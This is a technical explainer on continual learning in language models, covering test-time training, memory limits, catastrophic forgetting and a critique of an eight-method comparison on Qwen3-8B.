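Tandon and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 3 billion weights. For the 760-million-weight model at 8,000 tokens, TTT-E2E had a loss of 2.805, compared with 2.827 for full attention. On books, the largest TTT-E2E model kept a steady lead over full attention up to 128,000 tokens, while recurrent designs, which also use a fixed amount of memory, fell further behind as the text got longer.

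TTT-E2E's lead over full attention comes mostly from the early tokens and appears even in the first 1,000, before any gradient step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that this is because a fixed model must be ready for every possible continuation, while theirs only has to handle the current block. If so, the lead is weak evidence of memory. Better evidence is that TTT-E2E still matches full attention near the end of a long text, when most of it has left the model's window.

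TTT-E2E takes the same time per token however long the text is. On an H100 it processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention, and NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* reports that it was 35 times as fast at two million. If full attention's time per token grows linearly with the length of the text, these two figures imply that the methods are equally fast at around 27,000 tokens and full attention is faster below that. For the developer's day of 60,000 tokens, TTT-E2E would be about one and a half times as fast.

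TTT-E2E trains 3.4 times more slowly than full attention at 8,000 tokens, where most training takes place, but 1.2 times faster at 128,000. Tandon and colleagues think that faster software, or starting from an ordinary pretrained model, would remove most of the extra training time, but they have tried neither.

The method fails at finding a single detail. In one test, the 3-billion-weight models had to repeat a passkey hidden in irrelevant text.

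| Length of text | Share of the text inside the window | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 6% | 99% |

TTT-E2E found the passkey about as often as expected if it could only find passkeys still inside the window, so the gradient steps apparently did not help. An 8,000-token window covers roughly the last hour of the developer's day, so a port number mentioned early in the morning would drop out of the window well before noon.

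### In-Place TTT and dedicated memory modules

TTT-E2E needs a model trained for it from the start. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, adapt existing ones. They leave the architecture alone and change only the last matrix of feed-forward layers, W, with a simpler rule. For each token t in a block, the layer computes a vector zₜ, which W would normally multiply. The program also makes a target vector vₜ from the tokens that follow. After the block, it adds up the products:

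new W = old W + learning rate × Σ vₜzₜᵀ

When a later token produces a vector z′ similar to zₜ, the layer's output shifts towards vₜ, and so towards whatever came next the first time. For example, after the model has read "port 6380", the word "port" in a similar sentence makes those digits more likely. The updates within a layer don't depend on one another, so the program can calculate them for all blocks at once and then add them up, whereas TTT-E2E has to go through the blocks in order.

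The model still needs further training to use the rule well. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without In-Place TTT. On RULER, the method raised the score from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. These models kept full attention, so the changing weights supplemented the KV cache and saved no memory.

A more revealing test used new models with four billion weights and a short attention window. At 8,000 tokens, In-Place TTT raised their RULER score from 9.9% to 26.8%, while full attention scored 38.1%. A model trained to use its changing weights can therefore recover some details from them, which Saka's models, without that training, could not. At 16,000 tokens, twice the length used in training, the score rose only from 5.1% to 7.6%.

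Titans and Nested Learning, two designs by Ali Behrouz and colleagues, put the changing weights in dedicated memory modules. As Tandon and colleagues describe this family of methods, each module is a small network g that learns, while the model reads, to return a token's value when given its key:

loss = ‖g(k) − v‖²

The module has to reproduce the value from its own weights instead of looking up the stored pair, as attention would. Each module has its own loss, while TTT-E2E has a single loss at the end of the network. Tandon and colleagues compared TTT-E2E with a method closely related to Titans. That method had a slightly higher loss (2.818 against 2.805) and was just as bad at finding passkeys.

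When g is a single matrix, the module becomes a kind of linear attention, the fixed-size layer that many recent models already use. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) groups these designs together because in each one, earlier tokens update a compact state that later tokens read. This similarity probably explains why Saka's gradient steps improved two Qwen models with linear attention layers by less than 1%.

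### What a fixed-size memory loses first

In Qwen3-8B, the last matrices of the feed-forward layers in the final quarter of the network hold 453 million weights, according to Saka. At two bytes each, they take up 0.9 GB, and the cache for an 8,000-token window brings the total to 2.1 GB. A full KV cache would exceed that after about 14,000 tokens, which the developer would reach before the end of the second hour. The saving depends on how much memory the cache uses per token, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can cache a million tokens in 0.9 GB.

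The changing weights have plenty of room for the developer's words, since 0.9 GB could hold more than ten years of them as plain text. The trouble is that the updates pile everything into the same numbers. Under the rule of Feng and colleagues, a later vector z′ gets back

learning rate × Σ vₜ(zₜ · z′)

This returns the port number cleanly only if z′ is at right angles to the vectors of all the other tokens. In Qwen3-8B these vectors have 12,288 entries, so at most 12,288 of them can be at right angles to one another. The developer's day has 60,000 tokens, so some memories must overlap. If the project also has a PostgreSQL database on port 5432, the two ports will have similar vectors, and looking up one will return a mix of both ports' digits. Attention avoids this by keeping every pair separate and by using an exponential, which gives one good match nearly all the attention.

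Overlap does little harm to the naming rule because hundreds of function names push the weights in the same direction and their effects add up. But the port number may appear only once, and the program averages its gradient with those of the other tokens in a 1,000-token block.

Better update rules could reduce the blurring, but any fixed-size memory still has to discard something as the text grows, and training on average loss determines what it discards. A choice between two naming styles takes about one bit to store and improves the prediction of every function name. A port number takes up to 16 bits, because it can be any of 65,535 values, and it may help predict only a handful of tokens. A model that achieves a low average loss will therefore keep the naming style and discard the port number.

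NVIDIA compares test-time training to the brain and retrieval to a notepad, and argues that people's productivity depends mostly on their brains. That may be true of writing style or familiarity with the codebase, but the developer would still need retrieval for the port number.

### If nobody reset the weights

TTT-E2E starts each text from the same W₀, and Feng and colleagues restore the original weights at every document boundary so that one document can't leak into the next. The changed weights therefore serve the same purpose as a long KV cache, holding one conversation and disappearing when it ends. As with a cache, a provider could save them overnight and load them when the developer resumes the conversation. They would become lasting memory only if they carried over into new conversations on other subjects, and neither method was tested for this.

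Keeping the updated weights would mean storing a set for every user. At 16 bits each, Saka's 453 million weights take up 29 times as much space as the 31 MB adapter considered earlier. In practice they need twice that space, because each step changes them so little that rounding to 16 bits would erase the change. Saka kept a 32-bit copy, which for Qwen3-8B would be 1.8 GB per user, or 1.8 petabytes for a million users. The GPU would also have to read each user's version separately, but it already has to do that during a single conversation.

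Updating a small adapter instead saves storage but still takes a lot of memory while the model is answering. In *Online Learning for LLMs* (Derehag, 2026), a server updated an adapter for a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model straight after each answer, reusing the intermediate results from writing it. This took a third less time than sending the text to a separate trainer. But the server had to keep those results for every layer and token, which raised its peak memory from 3 to 16 GiB for a single user. The extra 13 GiB is more than Qwen3-8B's cache for the developer's whole day. The time saving would also shrink against a better trainer, since Derehag's separate trainer reprocessed the answer one token at a time instead of in parallel.

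As with an adapter, each update also makes the KV cache out of date, though only slightly. Gwern asks whether to discard the cache, tolerate the mismatch or save up the updates. Tolerating the mismatch seems to be fine within a text, because Rannen-Triki and colleagues did as well reusing old keys and values as recomputing them. They didn't test reusing a cache after months of updates.

Drift is a more serious problem. In the experiment with 100 books, a model whose weights were never reset lost about a third of the benefit. The developer might see the same effect when the assistant has to write a letter to a customer after a week of Python. Resetting whenever the subject changes would avoid this, but would also discard what the developer wanted the model to remember. Rannen-Triki and colleagues leave open how a program could tell when to reset.

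Errors would also accumulate, because next-token training treats all text as correct. If the assistant writes 6379 and the developer corrects it to 6380, the model trains on both numbers. TTT-E2E also trains on the model's own answers once they fill a block. Tandon and colleagues tested this over 8,000 generated tokens and found the text reasonable, but a mistake in that test could last only until the next reset.

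Saka's attempt to store facts deliberately suggests how much damage updating the weights could do. Saka trained Qwen3-4B on 30 facts in turn, 20 times each, without resetting the weights between facts. Afterwards the model could answer only 23% of reworded questions about them, and its score on school mathematics problems had fallen from 86.5% to 48.5%. Most of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the score still fell by 14 points under more lenient marking. Ordinary reading involves far less repetition, and Saka did not measure the effect of months of reading.

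Gwern expects forgetting to be a minor problem, because large models have spare capacity and the program can mix in some old data, perhaps 5%. Saka's model was small and trained only on the new facts, so its collapse doesn't refute his prediction.

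## Learning new things without losing old ones

Saka's model got worse at school mathematics after training on 30 facts, and SEAL forgot earlier passages as it learned later ones. In both cases, the new material and the old abilities used the same weights, and the training loss measured only how well the model learned the new material.

### How one gradient step damages an old fact

Suppose a tiny model chooses a function's naming style by adding up weights, where a total of +1 means snake_case and −1 means camelCase. The weight p applies to Python code, j to JavaScript code, and f to function names in either language. The model has already learned that the developer's project uses snake_case in Python, with p = 0.5, f = 0.5 and j = 0.

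The team now adds some JavaScript, with names in camelCase. For a JavaScript function, the model's score is f + j = 0.5. The target is −1, so the error is 1.5. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is 1.5 for both f and j, and zero for p because the example contains no Python. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step lowers f and j by 0.75 each.

| | p | f | j | Python score (should be +1) | JavaScript score (should be −1) |
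|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After the step | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1 |
| A better solution | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −1 |

The model now gets JavaScript exactly right but has lost three quarters of its Python score, even though the example didn't involve Python. The values in the last row would have satisfied both rules. The step didn't reach them because changing f reduces the new loss just as well as changing j. Nearly all the weights in Qwen3-8B are like f because they take part in processing every token.

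### Rehearsal, penalties and separate weights

Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training data. If the tiny model alternates between Python and JavaScript, each step does half as much damage as the one before, and the weights soon satisfy both rules. Dennis and colleagues rehearse everything by training a fresh adapter on all the facts so far, so their nightly training takes longer as the facts accumulate. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also points out that a provider may no longer have the old data. Someone who downloads an open model usually never had it.

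Elastic weight consolidation, which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced, makes important weights harder to move. Training minimises

loss on the new data + (λ/2) Σ Fₖ (θₖ − θₖ*)²

Here θₖ is a weight, θₖ* is its value after the old training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fₖ measures the weight's importance as the average squared sensitivity of the model's log probabilities on the old task to a small change in that weight. In the tiny model, F is 1 for p and f and 0 for j, which Python examples don't use. The penalty therefore holds f in place, and training ends at the better solution in the table. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed on small image tasks that the method greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning. For Qwen3-8B, storing the old values and the importances at two bytes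 each would take another 33 GB. Computing the importances also requires examples of whatever the model is supposed to keep.

Parameter isolation gives new material its own weights. A personal adapter protects the base model this way, but it doesn't protect what the adapter has already learned, because each day's training changes the same A and B matrices. Separate daily adapters would avoid that but bring back the problem of finding the right one.

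### Updating only the slots a new fact uses

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for automatically finding separate weights for each fact. The method needs a model with a memory layer, which replaces a feed-forward network, whose weights all act on every token, with a large table of slots, each containing a key and a value. The layer turns the token into a query, finds the keys that match it best and returns a weighted average of their values. This resembles attention, except that the keys and values are weights learned in training rather than computed from the context.

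The model has 1.3 billion weights and 22 layers. One layer has a table of a million slots, each with a value made up of 1,024 numbers. For each token, four heads select 32 slots each, so a token uses at most 128 of the million.

Updating every slot that a new text uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar and other general matters. The program therefore compares a slot's use in the new text with its normal use. Before fine-tuning, it records which slots the model uses in each of 1,000 batches of general web text. Then it gives every slot a score:

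score = share of the new batch's lookups × ln( 1,001 / (number of general batches that use the slot + 1) )

Search engines use this kind of formula, known as TF-IDF, to find the words that distinguish a document from others. A slot that receives 1% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 general batches scores 0.01 × ln 1 = 0. A slot that receives 0.1% of the lookups but appears in nine general batches scores 0.001 × ln 100.1 = 0.0046, so it ranks higher.

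The program updates the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else, including all the keys. In the tiny model, this would mean changing j and leaving f alone. A request that uses none of the 500 slots gets exactly the same answer as before.

To test this, Lin and colleagues rewrote 1,000 quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset as statements and taught them to the model one after another, using a batch of paraphrases for each. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, then fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with the sparse method, which learned the new facts at least as well as the others.

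Part of the gap comes from the optimiser. The sparse method used plain gradient steps, while the other two used a version of Adam. With plain steps, one LoRA run lost only about a third of its score on the old questions, but it reached only 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method. Scores on the old questions also started low, at about 0.14 out of 1 for the model without a memory layer, so the percentage losses are from a small base.

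For a typical fact, the paraphrases and the question shared 100 to 500 slots, often looked up at the names of people and things. In three examples that Lin and colleagues examined, updating 25 to 100 slots was enough for a correct answer. At 500 slots per fact, a million slots would hold only 2,000 facts without overlap. The counts of normal use also stay fixed during fine-tuning, so they protect what the model knew at the start but not what it has learned since, such as a port number it learned yesterday. A provider could add each day's lookups to the counts, though Lin and colleagues didn't try this.

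### Adding memory layers to an existing model

Qwen3-8B has no memory layers, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can be added to a model that is already trained. The University of Michigan team took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights and replaced three of its feed-forward networks with memory layers. This discarded trained weights and immediately made the model worse, so the team had to train the new layers on general conversations before teaching the model anything new.

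In the follow-up *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) also tried keeping the old networks and adding the memory beside them. They trained the model on 60,000 four-option medical exam questions and measured forgetting with trivia questions.

| Method | Medical questions | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% |
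| Memory in place of the old networks | 35.4% | 17.9% |
| Memory beside the old networks | 36.9% | 25.2% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% |

With the added memory, the model kept its old knowledge but improved only about half as much on the medical questions as it did with LoRA. These results use the team's own rule for choosing slots. With the TF-IDF rule, the same design gained 0.2 points, but a variant that also learned how strongly to weight the memory gained 2.5. Gupta and colleagues say they didn't separate the effects of sparse updates and the preparatory training on conversations.

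### RL's Razor: how far the answers move

Sparse memory finetuning limits forgetting by restricting which weights change. Another approach is to keep the model's answers close to what they were. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on given answers. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of runs at different settings for each task. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the fine-tuned ones lost much more. A seven-billion-weight robot-control model showed the same pattern.

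To find the cause, the researchers used a network small enough to train many times. It first learned to classify pictures of clothes, then to recognise whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, answering with any digit that was even or odd to match. The researchers measured how much worse it became at classifying clothes. The best predictor of this forgetting was KL(old ‖ new), the divergence between the network's answers before and after training, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The total change in the weights explained 34%, and the change weighted by each weight's importance, as in elastic weight consolidation, explained 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

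An invented example shows why reinforcement learning stays close to the old model. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the old model answers "4" with a probability of 50%, "8" with 10% and odd digits with 40%. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it can remove the odd answers and keep the even ones in their original proportion, at 83% and 17%. Fine-tuning on labels that happen to use "8" for every even digit pushes that answer towards 100%. Both new models are then always right, but KL(new ‖ old) is 0.51 for the first and 2.30 for the second. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and his co-authors prove that reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution with the smallest KL(new ‖ old).

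Two further tests suggest that distance from the old network matters more than the training method. The researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the old network's answers, and a network fine-tuned on those labels forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results. In a separate test on the chemistry questions, rewarding correct answers without punishing wrong ones worked about as well as doing both, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from training on the model's own output.

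*RL's Razor* doesn't explain why a large divergence on a new task should make a model forget old ones, and the link may be weaker than its results suggest. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, and larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.

### SDFT: practising with a teacher that has seen the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but a developer often has only an example of how to do something. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use such demonstrations in a method called self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT:

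1. The student, which is the model in training, receives a request and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the request together with a demonstration. At each position in the student's answer, it calculates how probable every possible next token would be.
3. The program moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. It then moves the teacher's weights a small part of the way, between 1% and 5%, towards the student's.

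This is context distillation in which the student practices on its own answers and each request has a different demonstration. The teacher has to be correct and close to the original model. On a test of tool use, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the tasks without demonstrations and all of them with one. This teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

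Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three skills separately. The table gives accuracy on the new skill and the average on six older benchmarks, which was 65.5% before training.

| Skill | Accuracy before training | Ordinary fine-tuning: new, old | SDFT: new, old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2%, 53.4% | 70.2%, 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2%, 56.0% | 70.6%, 65.4% |
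| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5%, 60.2% | 40.2%, 65.4% |

On average, SDFT learned more than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot far less, but it still caused some losses. After the chemistry training, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with SDFT and to 35.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. A model trained on the three skills in sequence kept the earlier ones with SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each skill as it learned the next.

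SDFT can also teach facts. The researchers collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, roughly as much text as the developer produces in three days, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. After training on the articles alone, the model answered 9% of the questions fully correctly. It reached 80% with ordinary fine-tuning on the questions and answers and 89% with SDFT, close to the 91% it achieved with the right article in its context. When the teacher was given only the article, without the written answer, SDFT's score fell to 75%.

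SDFT has an advantage over OpenClaw-RL's hints for the developer's port number. The limits on the hints left a push of only 0.02 towards the unexpected digit 8, but the version of the loss that worked best in SDFT has no such limits. If the teacher gives the 8 a probability of 98% and the student gives it 2%, the push is 0.96.

SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Its success also depends on how well the model learns from a demonstration in its context. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a three-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points with seven billion weights and by seven points with 14 billion. Student models sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" from a teacher model that had a text in its context. All the runs updated the full set of weights, so they don't show how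 well SDFT would work with a small personal adapter.

### Longer sequences bring forgetting back

Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had underestimated forgetting because they used old benchmarks that the models might already have seen in training. They trained a Qwen model with four billion weights, which reads images as well as text, on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts.

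| Method | Average just after learning each task | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning still forgot less than fine-tuned models, but they lost 11 to 14 points. Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting comes from changes in the model's behaviour on old tasks. Divergence on the new task indicates those changes only when the old and new tasks are similar.

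The CPO method revives the idea behind elastic weight consolidation, but needs no old data and no separate calculation of each weight's importance. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalises further changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights left the final average at 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters.

Self-distillation has also failed in some tests. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO, a close relative of SDFT whose teacher sees extra information such as a correct solution or feedback. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen teacher, the model's score on competition mathematics rose from 32.7% to 56.4%, then fell to 34.4% by the end of training. Its tool-use score ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. A model trained with GRPO at first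 improved only to 44.7% in mathematics, but it finished above its starting score in every area. When the SDPO teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, a rate also included in the SDFT experiments' search for good settings, the model collapsed after the third task.

Wang and colleagues explain that a teacher given one solution favours that solution's wording and format, even when other answers would be just as good. Training therefore changes the student's behaviour more than the task requires. A teacher that follows the student closely also picks up the student's quirks and reinforces them. Updating the teacher only once every ten steps raised the average score after mathematics training from 65.3% to 71.8%.

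In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in mathematical reasoning. A teacher that is given the answer rarely expresses doubt, so the student learns to stop expressing doubt too, and performance fell by up to 40%. The same could happen to the developer's assistant, which has to question its first explanation when it investigates failing tests.

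These failures involve SDPO rather than SDFT, so they don't refute the original results. But *iSDFT* (2026) argues that SDFT also pulls the student all the way to the teacher, which favours learning over retention, and proposes a more cautious target. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that self-distillation can preserve old solutions that ordinary fine-tuning would overwrite. According to a review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), the evidence mostly suggests that ordinary fine-tuning forgets most and reinforcement learning least, with self-distillation in between. But the review also cites a study in which SDPO forgot less than GRPO, so it is unsettled whether self-distillation or reinforcement learning forgets less.

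These experiments used short sequences, with three skills for SDFT, four subjects for SDPO and five tasks for CPO. The sparse memory experiment covered 1,000 facts, but in one run on one kind of material. An assistant that trained every working night would be updated about 250 times a year. SDFT lost one point on the older benchmarks after its chemistry training, and none of these experiments ran long enough to show whether such losses level off or keep adding up. The models also had at most 14 billion weights, which makes them far smaller than the ones most people use.

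## Eight methods tested on the same sequence of changes

The experiments so far used different models, data and scores, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. In July 2026, researchers tested eight methods under the same protocol on Qwen3-8B, the developer's own model. Some of the methods change the prompt, some the weights and some a compressed context, but the researchers ran the same tests on all of them after each stage of learning.

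### Backward and forward transfer

After every stage, the researchers test the model on all the stages, including those it hasn't reached. The scores form a matrix in which R(i, j) is the accuracy on stage j after training on stage i. Suppose the developer's assistant spends a month on the project's naming rules, a month on its server addresses and a month on finding out why tests fail at random. With invented scores:

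| | Naming | Servers | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| After the naming month | 90% | 0% | 42% |
| After the server month | 80% | 75% | 46% |
| After the debugging month | 60% | 65% | 55% |

Backward transfer measures what later training did to the earlier stages. With T stages, the usual formula is

backward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(T, j) − R(j, j)], for j from 1 to T − 1

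Here it is ½ × [(60 − 90) + (65 − 75)] = −20 points. Forward transfer measures how much earlier stages helped with a stage before the model trained on it. If b(j) is the score before any training,

forward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)], for j from 2 to T

which gives ½ × [(0 − 0) + (46 − 40)] = +3 points. The servers add nothing to this figure and never could, because no amount of earlier work lets the assistant guess a port.

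A frozen model scores zero on both measures, which looks better than −20, so final accuracy matters too. In the example, average accuracy rose from 23% to 60%.

Backward transfer also counts every loss of earlier performance as harm, even when the old answer should change. If the team moves Redis, the assistant should stop giving the old port, but a test with the old port in its answer key would count this as forgetting. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) trace this practice to an often unstated assumption that a lifelong learner should end up close to a model trained on all the tasks together. The eight-method comparison partly avoids the problem by testing changed and unchanged facts separately.

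### The eight methods

GEPA and ACE improve the prompt without changing the weights. In GEPA (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025), a model attempts a few tasks, reads the record of its attempts and any error messages, and revises its instructions. If the revision scores better on the same tasks, the program keeps it and tests it on a larger set. The program then picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that did best on at least one example, so a prompt that solves a rare kind of problem can still be chosen even if its average score is mediocre. Across six tasks, Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA beat GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

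ACE builds a playbook of short lessons from the model's attempts. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which introduced it, warns against having a model rewrite all its notes at every step, because the model tends to shrink them to a brief summary and lose the details. In the July comparison, ACE could only add entries, up to a limit of 50,000 tokens.

The other six methods train something:

- SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on given answers.
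- SDFT is self-distillation from demonstrations.
- GRPO makes several attempts at each task, eight in this case, and makes those that scored above the group's average more probable.
- SDPO is the relative of SDFT that learns from feedback or from a successful attempt.
- Cartridges trains a small KV cache to stand in for a long text.
- In-Place TTT updates some of the weights while the model reads.

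In each stage, SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO made one pass over 500 examples in batches of 32, which is about 16 gradient steps. The overnight runs by Dennis and colleagues used roughly a thousand times as many.

### Three unrelated tasks

The first sequence consists of choosing software tools, answering questions about financial reports and answering multiple-choice biology questions. Each task requires its own answer format, and a right answer in the wrong format scores zero. The prompt-based methods learned each stage quickly but did worse on other tasks. SDFT and SDPO accumulated skills more steadily, while Cartridges and In-Place TTT hardly helped the model learn new tasks.

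Because the tasks require strict answer formats, this is partly a test of whether a model remembers how to present its answers. An instruction to put a number in a box is correct for the finance questions but causes failures on the tool tasks. *RIZZ* (2026) describes a system that avoids such conflicts by keeping separate playbooks for different families of tasks and sending each request to the right one. A provider could likewise save the prompt from each stage, which would take up only a few kilobytes. Some of the forgetting therefore comes from carrying one prompt through all three stages, which a provider wouldn't have to do in practice.

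### Changed Wikipedia facts

For the second sequence, the researchers compared four snapshots of Wikipedia taken between November 2025 and February 2026. Each of the three stages has 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. Another 50 unchanged facts show whether learning the new ones does any harm. An answer counts as correct if its words overlap enough with the reference.

GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 18% in the first stage and 24% in the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 32% to 26%. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts without a matching loss on unchanged facts. SDFT's score on unchanged facts dropped from about 30% to 15%. Cartridges and In-Place TTT preserved the unchanged facts best but learned almost nothing new.

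The paper's appendix undermines the researchers' conclusion that SDFT and SDPO corrupt facts that should have stayed the same. Many of the supposed changes were only edits to wording or lists. For example, one test item gives Buenos Aires as the new answer to which city is twinned with São Paulo, although a city can have many twins. When the researchers filtered out such items and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the damage to unchanged facts disappeared. In these revised results, SFT and SDFT neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones, while SDPO and GRPO reached about 22% on the last set of changed facts. For SDPO, the untrained model's score was 17%.

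With 50 test questions, GEPA's loss of 6 points is three questions. The paper doesn't say whether the 50 changed facts in the test were among the 500 used for training. If they weren't, training could not have taught them, since learning the name of one company's new chief executive doesn't help a model name another's. GEPA had an advantage on this test because it chose its prompts by their scores on the test facts and could write new facts into the prompt.

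The methods also received different material. SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO trained on questions and answers, while Cartridges and In-Place TTT worked from whole articles. The articles for Cartridges deliberately included those about the unchanged test facts, which makes its good retention less impressive. By the third stage, Cartridges had to compress about 1,484 articles into 2,048 cache entries per layer, or between one and two entries per article, so it is not surprising that it failed to learn individual facts.

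SDFT did much better on the natural disasters of 2025, but Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on questions and answers with about five times as much text as the articles. The July comparison trained on one short question per changed fact, in a single pass, so its low scores reflect the small amount of training more than the method.

### Six years of financial filings

The third sequence resembles a job whose rules shift slowly. The model reads a company's annual report to American regulators, typically 10,000 to 13,000 tokens long, and predicts whether the share price will rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trains on about 500 reports from each year from 2015 to 2020, in chronological order. Qwen3-8B starts at around 50% accuracy, no better than chance.

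SDFT's accuracy stayed at about 50% on past years and rose to about 62% on future years. Cartridges scored between 55% and 58% on both. GRPO got worse, probably because share prices gave it a noisy reward, and SFT stayed near chance. In-Place TTT averaged 47%. GEPA produced general advice about financial analysis that didn't help with later years, although a simple rule of reading only certain sections of the reports would have made money before the pandemic.

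SDFT's 62% is weaker evidence than it looks. The future score averages over fewer years as training proceeds, until only 2020 is left. Each year has 50 test reports, so 62% means 31 correct predictions. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, and the researchers had several methods and years to choose from, which makes it more likely that one of the scores would be this high by chance. A model that had only learned to favour one answer would also do well in any year when most shares moved that way. We would want to know how often "up" was the right answer in 2020 before concluding that SDFT had learned something about markets.

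### An agent that changes its own surroundings

In the last setting, an agent uses web applications, and each step depends on earlier ones. In Gmail, for example, the agent creates a label, renames it and applies it to a particular email. After each step, a program checks the state of the application to determine whether the agent succeeded.

The researchers tested only two methods here, on models of different sizes. With an ACE playbook, Qwen3-32B completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on successful runs by larger models raised its success on three-step chains from zero to 40%. The fine-tuned model completed 20% of five-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

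Longer chains are harder even for an agent that never loses track, because each step is another chance to fail. If every step had the same independent chance of success, the fine-tuned model's results would imply a per-step success rate of 74% for three-step chains, 72% for five-step chains and 76% for ten-step chains. Because these rates are so similar, compounding errors could explain nearly all of the decline in completed chains as length increases. Other models had more trouble with length. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite completed 47% of single steps but no ten-step chains, despite a context window of a million tokens.

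There was also no separate test set. ACE learned from 25 to 30 chains, and Gmail had only 30 of each length, so the playbook probably contained lessons from many of the chains it was tested on. The result is still useful to a developer whose assistant repeats similar jobs every week, but it doesn't show that the lessons would help with a new job or that a playbook is better than fine-tuning.

### How the tested methods differ from the originals

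The SDPO in this comparison differs from the algorithm that Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The original corrects the student's answer token by token, much as OpenClaw-RL's hints do. The comparison's version, according to its appendix, takes pairs of complete answers and makes the higher-scoring one more probable relative to the other. This loses the token-level detail that gives the original its advantage. In the original paper, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 57.5% to 68.5% on a tool-use test from the same dataset, and GRPO raised it to 67.7%, after up to five hours of training. SDPO scored 80.9% on chemistry questions to GRPO's 74.5%, but GRPO was about three points ahead on biology. Because the algorithms differ, the comparison's SDPO results can neither confirm nor refute these figures.

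SDFT has a milder version of the same problem. The comparison attributes its stability to the model learning from its own previous state. In the original method, anything new the model learns comes from the demonstration in the teacher's context. If the teacher here was an older copy without a demonstration, the model could not have learned anything new from it. The original method also needs one attempt per request, while the comparison used eight.

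The researchers started each cartridge from random text instead of the opening of the document. At each stage they trained a new cartridge on everything so far, so it had little chance to forget earlier stages. In-Place TTT got 50 training steps per stage, or at most 52 million tokens, whereas Feng and colleagues had used about 35 billion to prepare a smaller model. SFT used a tenth of SDFT's learning rate on two of the sequences because it collapsed at the higher rate.

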